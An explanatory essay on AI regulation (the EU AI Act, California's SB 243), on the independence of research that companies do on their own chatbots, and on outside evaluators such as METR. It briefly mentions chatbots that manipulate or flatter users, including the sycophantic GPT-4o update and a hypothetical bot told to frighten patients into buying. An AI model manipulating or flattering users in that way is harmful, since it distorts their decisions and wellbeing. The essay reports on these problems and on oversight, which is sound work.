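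Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

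A company can break the first ban without intending the harm. But a regulator would still have to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive, that it changed what people did, and that significant harm was at least likely. This would be difficult to show for ordinary sycophancy. A supplement company's chatbot with hidden instructions to frighten patients into buying would be a much clearer case.

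The Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or sorts emergency patients by urgency. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The Act specifically mentions the risk of overreliance. But it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could provide a stop button and a warning without measuring whether its staff notice mistakes.

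Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and triage, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Whether a hospital in the EU already has to comply depends on whether that delay took legal effect in time. A general chatbot that answers the woman's question about her tablets would not usually count as high-risk. But under a separate rule with the same original start date, its maker has to ensure she knows she is dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

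California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must:

- tell people that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to a crisis service
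- remind users whom they know to be under 18, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from those users.

People harmed because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law's definition may well cover general chatbots like ChatGPT, since some people use them for company, but the phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs" is open to interpretation.

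The law can require a feature for some users and leave it optional for others. If California's law covers a chatbot, the operator must provide break reminders in long conversations to a user it knows is 15, but can choose whether to provide them to adults. The law also requires referrals to a crisis line, but it does not require operators to train a model to recognise delusions or to encourage a lonely adult to ring a friend.

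From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Companies have so far disclosed such figures only voluntarily. The counts won't show how many people who needed a referral never got one, or how many of those referred contacted the service.

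## Who can check research that companies do on their own products

Much of what researchers know about ordinary chatbot use comes from the companies that sell the chatbots. When OpenAI studies ChatGPT or Anthropic studies Claude, the company chooses the questions, holds the data, employs most of the authors and profits from the product, so the results can mislead even if its researchers are careful and honest.

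Suppose a company could find out how often people change the dose of a prescribed drug after asking its chatbot. It could distort the public's picture in four ways:

- It never studies the question, perhaps because its lawyers would rather not have the answer.
- It measures something more convenient, such as whether users gave the advice a thumbs up.
- It finds that many people changed their dose and doesn't publish the figure.
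- It publishes the figure and leaves the chatbot as it is.

Readers can often spot a poor measure, because a published paper has to describe it, but they can't see studies a company never ran or results it never released. They may notice that a company hasn't acted on a finding, but they seldom learn why.

Researchers acting in good faith can still measure a product's effects poorly. Suppose they test a chatbot on ten unrelated measures of wellbeing. The chatbot affects none of them, but each has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A company that announces only that benefit misleads people, even if it reports the result accurately. The MIT Media Lab guarded against this in its 28-day ChatGPT trial by registering its plan in advance.

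### What happened to research at Meta

The most detailed evidence of all four distortions comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It concerns social media and virtual reality (VR), not chatbots, but the conflict of interest is the same.

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research since 2021 (The Star, *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*, 2025). One of them, Jason Sattizahn, told the US Senate in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that lawyers had blocked whole studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. He said they also made researchers redesign studies to collect less incriminating data, ruled out certain analyses, and decided how to word reports and which colleagues could see them. As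 a result, he said, researchers often lacked the evidence to argue for safety features.

A letter released by the Office of Senator Blackburn gives an example of the first distortion. It cites guidance that barred researchers from asking teenagers survey questions that might lead the teenagers to talk about dieting or body image.

Meta denied that lawyers could approve or reject research projects, and said they never edited results. Its spokeswoman called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", but another of the researchers rejected that description (Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*). Meta also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in VR since 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers had done many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they were describing.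 The number of studies can't settle the dispute, because it is about what researchers were allowed to ask.

Sattizahn also said Meta had erased data on sexual harm to a child under 13. Meta said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent. Sattizahn answered that the researchers had interviewed the mother with her consent and recorded nothing that identified the child. The interview record would be the best evidence of who is right, but by his account it no longer exists.

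The best-known case of an unpublished result is Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen of people who stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to court filings described in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). In the filings, a law firm suing Meta on behalf of American school districts alleges that the company stopped the work, kept the findings to itself and later told Congress that it could not quantify harm to teenage girls.

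Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study stopped because its method was flawed. According to LegalReader, he described it as a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and said they could not. This is a serious objection, since people who expect to feel better without Facebook may say that they do. But the Stanford researchers who asked people to give up AI for two weeks faced the same problem, and they disclosed it when they published their results. According to the filings, at least one Meta employee thought the Mercury findings were valid.

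### When research becomes evidence in court

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Meta was accused of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about their effects on children's mental health (AP (2026)). It lost a second jury trial in Los Angeles the same week. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts and that it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers. In August a judge ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million, on top of the $375 million in penalties from the New Mexico jury (Gil (2026), *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*).

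Jurors in the two trials saw internal studies, including research that linked using Facebook less to lower depression and anxiety. Vanian (2026), in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, pointed out that Facebook had hired social scientists partly to show it was serious about understanding its effects, and that their work could now become a liability. An AI company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safest not to study loneliness among its users.

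However, the New Mexico jury's finding concerned hiding knowledge, so a company could also conclude that it should publish its research. What companies decide will depend on whether courts treat published research as a sign of care or mainly as proof that the company knew about a problem. Lawmakers could weaken the incentive to avoid research by requiring companies to measure certain things, as California will do from 2027 with its annual count of referrals to crisis services.

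### Publication rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The evidence about AI companies is thinner and mostly concerns publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers. Seven current and former scientists there told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. They also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

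Google DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. A six-month delay in publishing a new training technique is ordinary commercial secrecy and would do little harm to the study of users. The reported reluctance to expose weaknesses is more worrying, because good studies of overreliance or manipulation expose them. Still, neither account includes an example of a user study that the company held back, and in 2026 the company published Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on how Gemini can manipulate people.

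At OpenAI, the dispute was about economic research, and Tom Cunningham left the team responsible for it in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays reporting by WIRED. WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had left, and that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing on subjects such as job losses. A year earlier, Miles Brundage, the company's head of policy research, left, saying he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him.

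OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but added that it was "not just a research institution" and that people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes of the technology it had released. Taking that responsibility is compatible with publishing unfavourable findings first.

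According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who is known for managing political crises. This put the research under an executive whose job includes defending the company's reputation. The arrangement matters for the study of users because Chatterji and Cunningham both worked on *How People Use ChatGPT*, the company's largest account of ordinary use. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone altered that paper, but they do give reason to wonder which other papers the team might otherwise have written.

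An omission can also have an innocent cause. *How People Use ChatGPT* left out people who said they were under 18, which protects children's privacy but means the study can't show how children use ChatGPT. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* quotes Kate Blocker, who sees "a significant gap" in research on how chatbots affect children's development.

The clearest example of a company failing to act on findings is OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk.

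### The case for company research

Companies still have good reasons to do this research. They can see what people do when no experimenter has set the task, and on a scale that no university trial can match. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than three million conversations, whereas a trial with a thousand people would contain hardly any examples of the rarest problems.

Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update four days after its release started, before an outside team could have finished recruiting participants for a study. But the same freedom to act quickly had let the company release the update despite its own testers' unease, so speed helps users only if someone at the company is willing to act on bad news.

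Companies have also published results that they might have preferred not to find. Anthropic reported that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude could distort their judgement. In a trial that came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin found that programmers learned less with an AI assistant. Readers can't tell whether these two papers include all of the company's unwelcome findings or only a small share of them.

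A gloomy result doesn't always go against a company's interests. Anthropic's chief executive often warns that AI could automate much white-collar work, and eWeek notes that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Whether or not Sacks was right, a finding that AI in general is powerful and risky does little harm to a company with a reputation for caution. A better test of its openness would be whether it published a finding that its own chatbot gives worse medical advice than a rival's.

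Companies could make unpublished research easier to count by listing every large user study on a public register before it starts. They could keep the details confidential for a while. If the register showed 30 studies and only 12 papers had appeared three years later, outsiders could ask about the other 18.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic has tested whether outsiders can use a company's records without reading its users' conversations. From February 2026 it worked with Stanford's SALT Lab, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, and METR. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May, and Anthropic published early results in August. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

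The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for the company's analysis tool. The researchers tested their questions on the public WildChat dataset and revised them. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff then reviewed the final versions, and the tool ran on Anthropic's servers. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations, and had about 60 days to analyse them and share a first write-up.

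By contract, Anthropic could review the work on only four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could otherwise publish what they liked, even if it was inconvenient for the company. Accuracy is the ground that a company could most easily abuse, since it can call almost any unwelcome sentence inaccurate. Anthropic says it used this right to request corrections to descriptions of how the tool works, and did not ask for changes to the conclusions. Under its privacy rules, an unflattering finding, such as a large group of users asking for advice on how to cheat on their partners, is not a breach of privacy.

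These terms are much better than those Sattizahn described. Lawyers reviewed the research in both cases, but Anthropic says it did not steer the questions based on whether the answers might make it look bad, and the three groups are free to contradict the company publicly.

The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's goodwill. The company chose groups that it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and had the final say over which results to share. A group that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic has since released the same aggregate results to everyone, so researchers who don't hope to work with the company can examine them too.

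### What Anthropic withheld

Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read the description of every group of conversations. They shared most descriptions of misuse, but edited or removed those that explained how people had got around Claude's safeguards, and told the researchers why.

| Study | Groups edited or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
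| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out the question whose results Anthropic withheld altogether because it suspected a problem with the wording. That may well have been the right decision, but the Oxford researchers could not read the conversations to check, and a company could give the same reason for removing a result that was merely embarrassing. It would be safer to let an outside referee see the results before the company removes them.

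Even totals can reveal something about individuals. If a group contains 100 conversations, and the tool reports that 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach unless it helps to identify someone. The Imperial College London specialists who tried and failed to identify users acted as determined outsiders, with access to any public source and $1,000 of Claude credits.

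### Why questions that worked on WildChat could fail on Claude

The researchers could check Claude's answers against the conversations in WildChat, but the same question, put to the same model, can work well on one set of conversations and badly on another.

Suppose researchers test a question that asks Claude whether the user in a conversation is handing over an important decision. In this invented example, Claude answers correctly for 95% of casual and creative conversations, where the answer is nearly always no, and for 70% of conversations about work, where it is harder to tell. If 80% of the test conversations are casual or creative, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%, and the researchers approve the question on that basis. If only 20% of the real conversations are casual or creative, accuracy falls to 75%.

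They could reduce this problem by checking accuracy separately for each kind of conversation and then weighting the figures to match Claude's traffic. This works only if WildChat has enough conversations of each kind, and it can't help with uses that WildChat lacks. They could also ask a few hundred Claude users for permission to read their conversations, and test the questions on those.

### Early results from Oxford and METR

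The Stanford group's findings on how people hand work to Claude were ready first. The Oxford researchers studied how people seem to feel during a conversation. People tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They were more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric. States such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment followed much the same pattern as in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

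The link between Claude's warmth and users' happiness does not show that warmth makes people happier. Cheerful users may prompt warmer replies, and the same model judged both sides of each conversation, so a bias in how it judges pleasant exchanges may have affected both ratings. Anthropic's published accuracy tests did not cover judgements of users' feelings. An experiment that varied Claude's warmth at random could establish what causes what, and would require the company to change the product for some users.

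METR is studying how much time programmers save by using AI. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimate with the time taken using different Claude models. Early results suggest newer models save considerably more time. METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated.

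A correlation shows that Claude's time estimates tend to be higher for longer tasks, but they could still all be too high. If a task would take someone an hour without AI and takes 40 minutes with it, the true speedup is 1.5 times. If Claude estimates that the task would have taken two hours without AI, the speedup appears to be 3 times. Comparisons between models are safer, because doubling every estimate doesn't change the ratio between the models' speedups. But people aren't randomly assigned to models, and those who switch to a new one immediately may be better or keener programmers.

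### Checking without the company's permission

Researchers can also study chatbots without a company's consent. They could learn much more from some methods than from others about, for instance, people who change their medication.

Anyone can read the conversations in a public dataset like WildChat and rerun another team's analysis. A researcher could find examples in which a chatbot told someone to halve a dose, and see how it happened. But she couldn't estimate how common this is on ChatGPT or Claude, whose users and models are different, or find out what the person did next.

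People can also download their own conversations and donate them to researchers. A donor can answer a questionnaire as well, and could let the researcher look at her prescriptions. That would connect the advice with what she did, which neither WildChat nor Anthropic's pilot can do. But most people won't take part, and those who regret following a chatbot's advice may be embarrassed to share it. A company could help by making it easy for users to download their conversations and leaving the study to others.

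Independent trials are the best way to show cause and effect. Bean and colleagues didn't need a company's permission to find that people using medical chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone, and the Stanford team could block access to AI without OpenAI's help. A trial can't ethically give patients dangerous advice about real medicines, so it has to use invented cases or safe decisions. Trials are also slow, and an outside team usually can't change how the product behaves.

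These methods can check a company's conclusions without reproducing its study. If OpenAI reported that people rarely act on bad medical advice, and donated records showed that many donors had done so, the company would have to explain the difference. If the results agreed, the company's findings, which come from a much larger sample, would become more believable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

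Since autumn 2026, companies have also let some outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

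*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first assessment under this arrangement, shows how much that exception can matter. It states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

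SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. These concerns are fair, but METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

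In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. They have more freedom than METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication (METR, 2026).

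Effects on users do not appear to be a main part of this work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that embedded evaluators should verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment and training. METR's first subject was how far AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had earlier described outside assessments as tests of "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Serious harm to a user might count as an incident, and a promise to test for emotional reliance might count as a safety commitment, but a slow rise in loneliness would probably not count as either.

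The companies could extend evaluators' remit fairly cheaply. Evaluators with the same access as employees could read the list of unpublished studies of users, ask why each one had stopped, and check whether the published papers were typical of the rest. With users' consent, they could also read a random sample of conversations and compare their own judgements with the output of the company's classifiers. They would need training in research on people, which takes different skills from testing whether a model can build a weapon.
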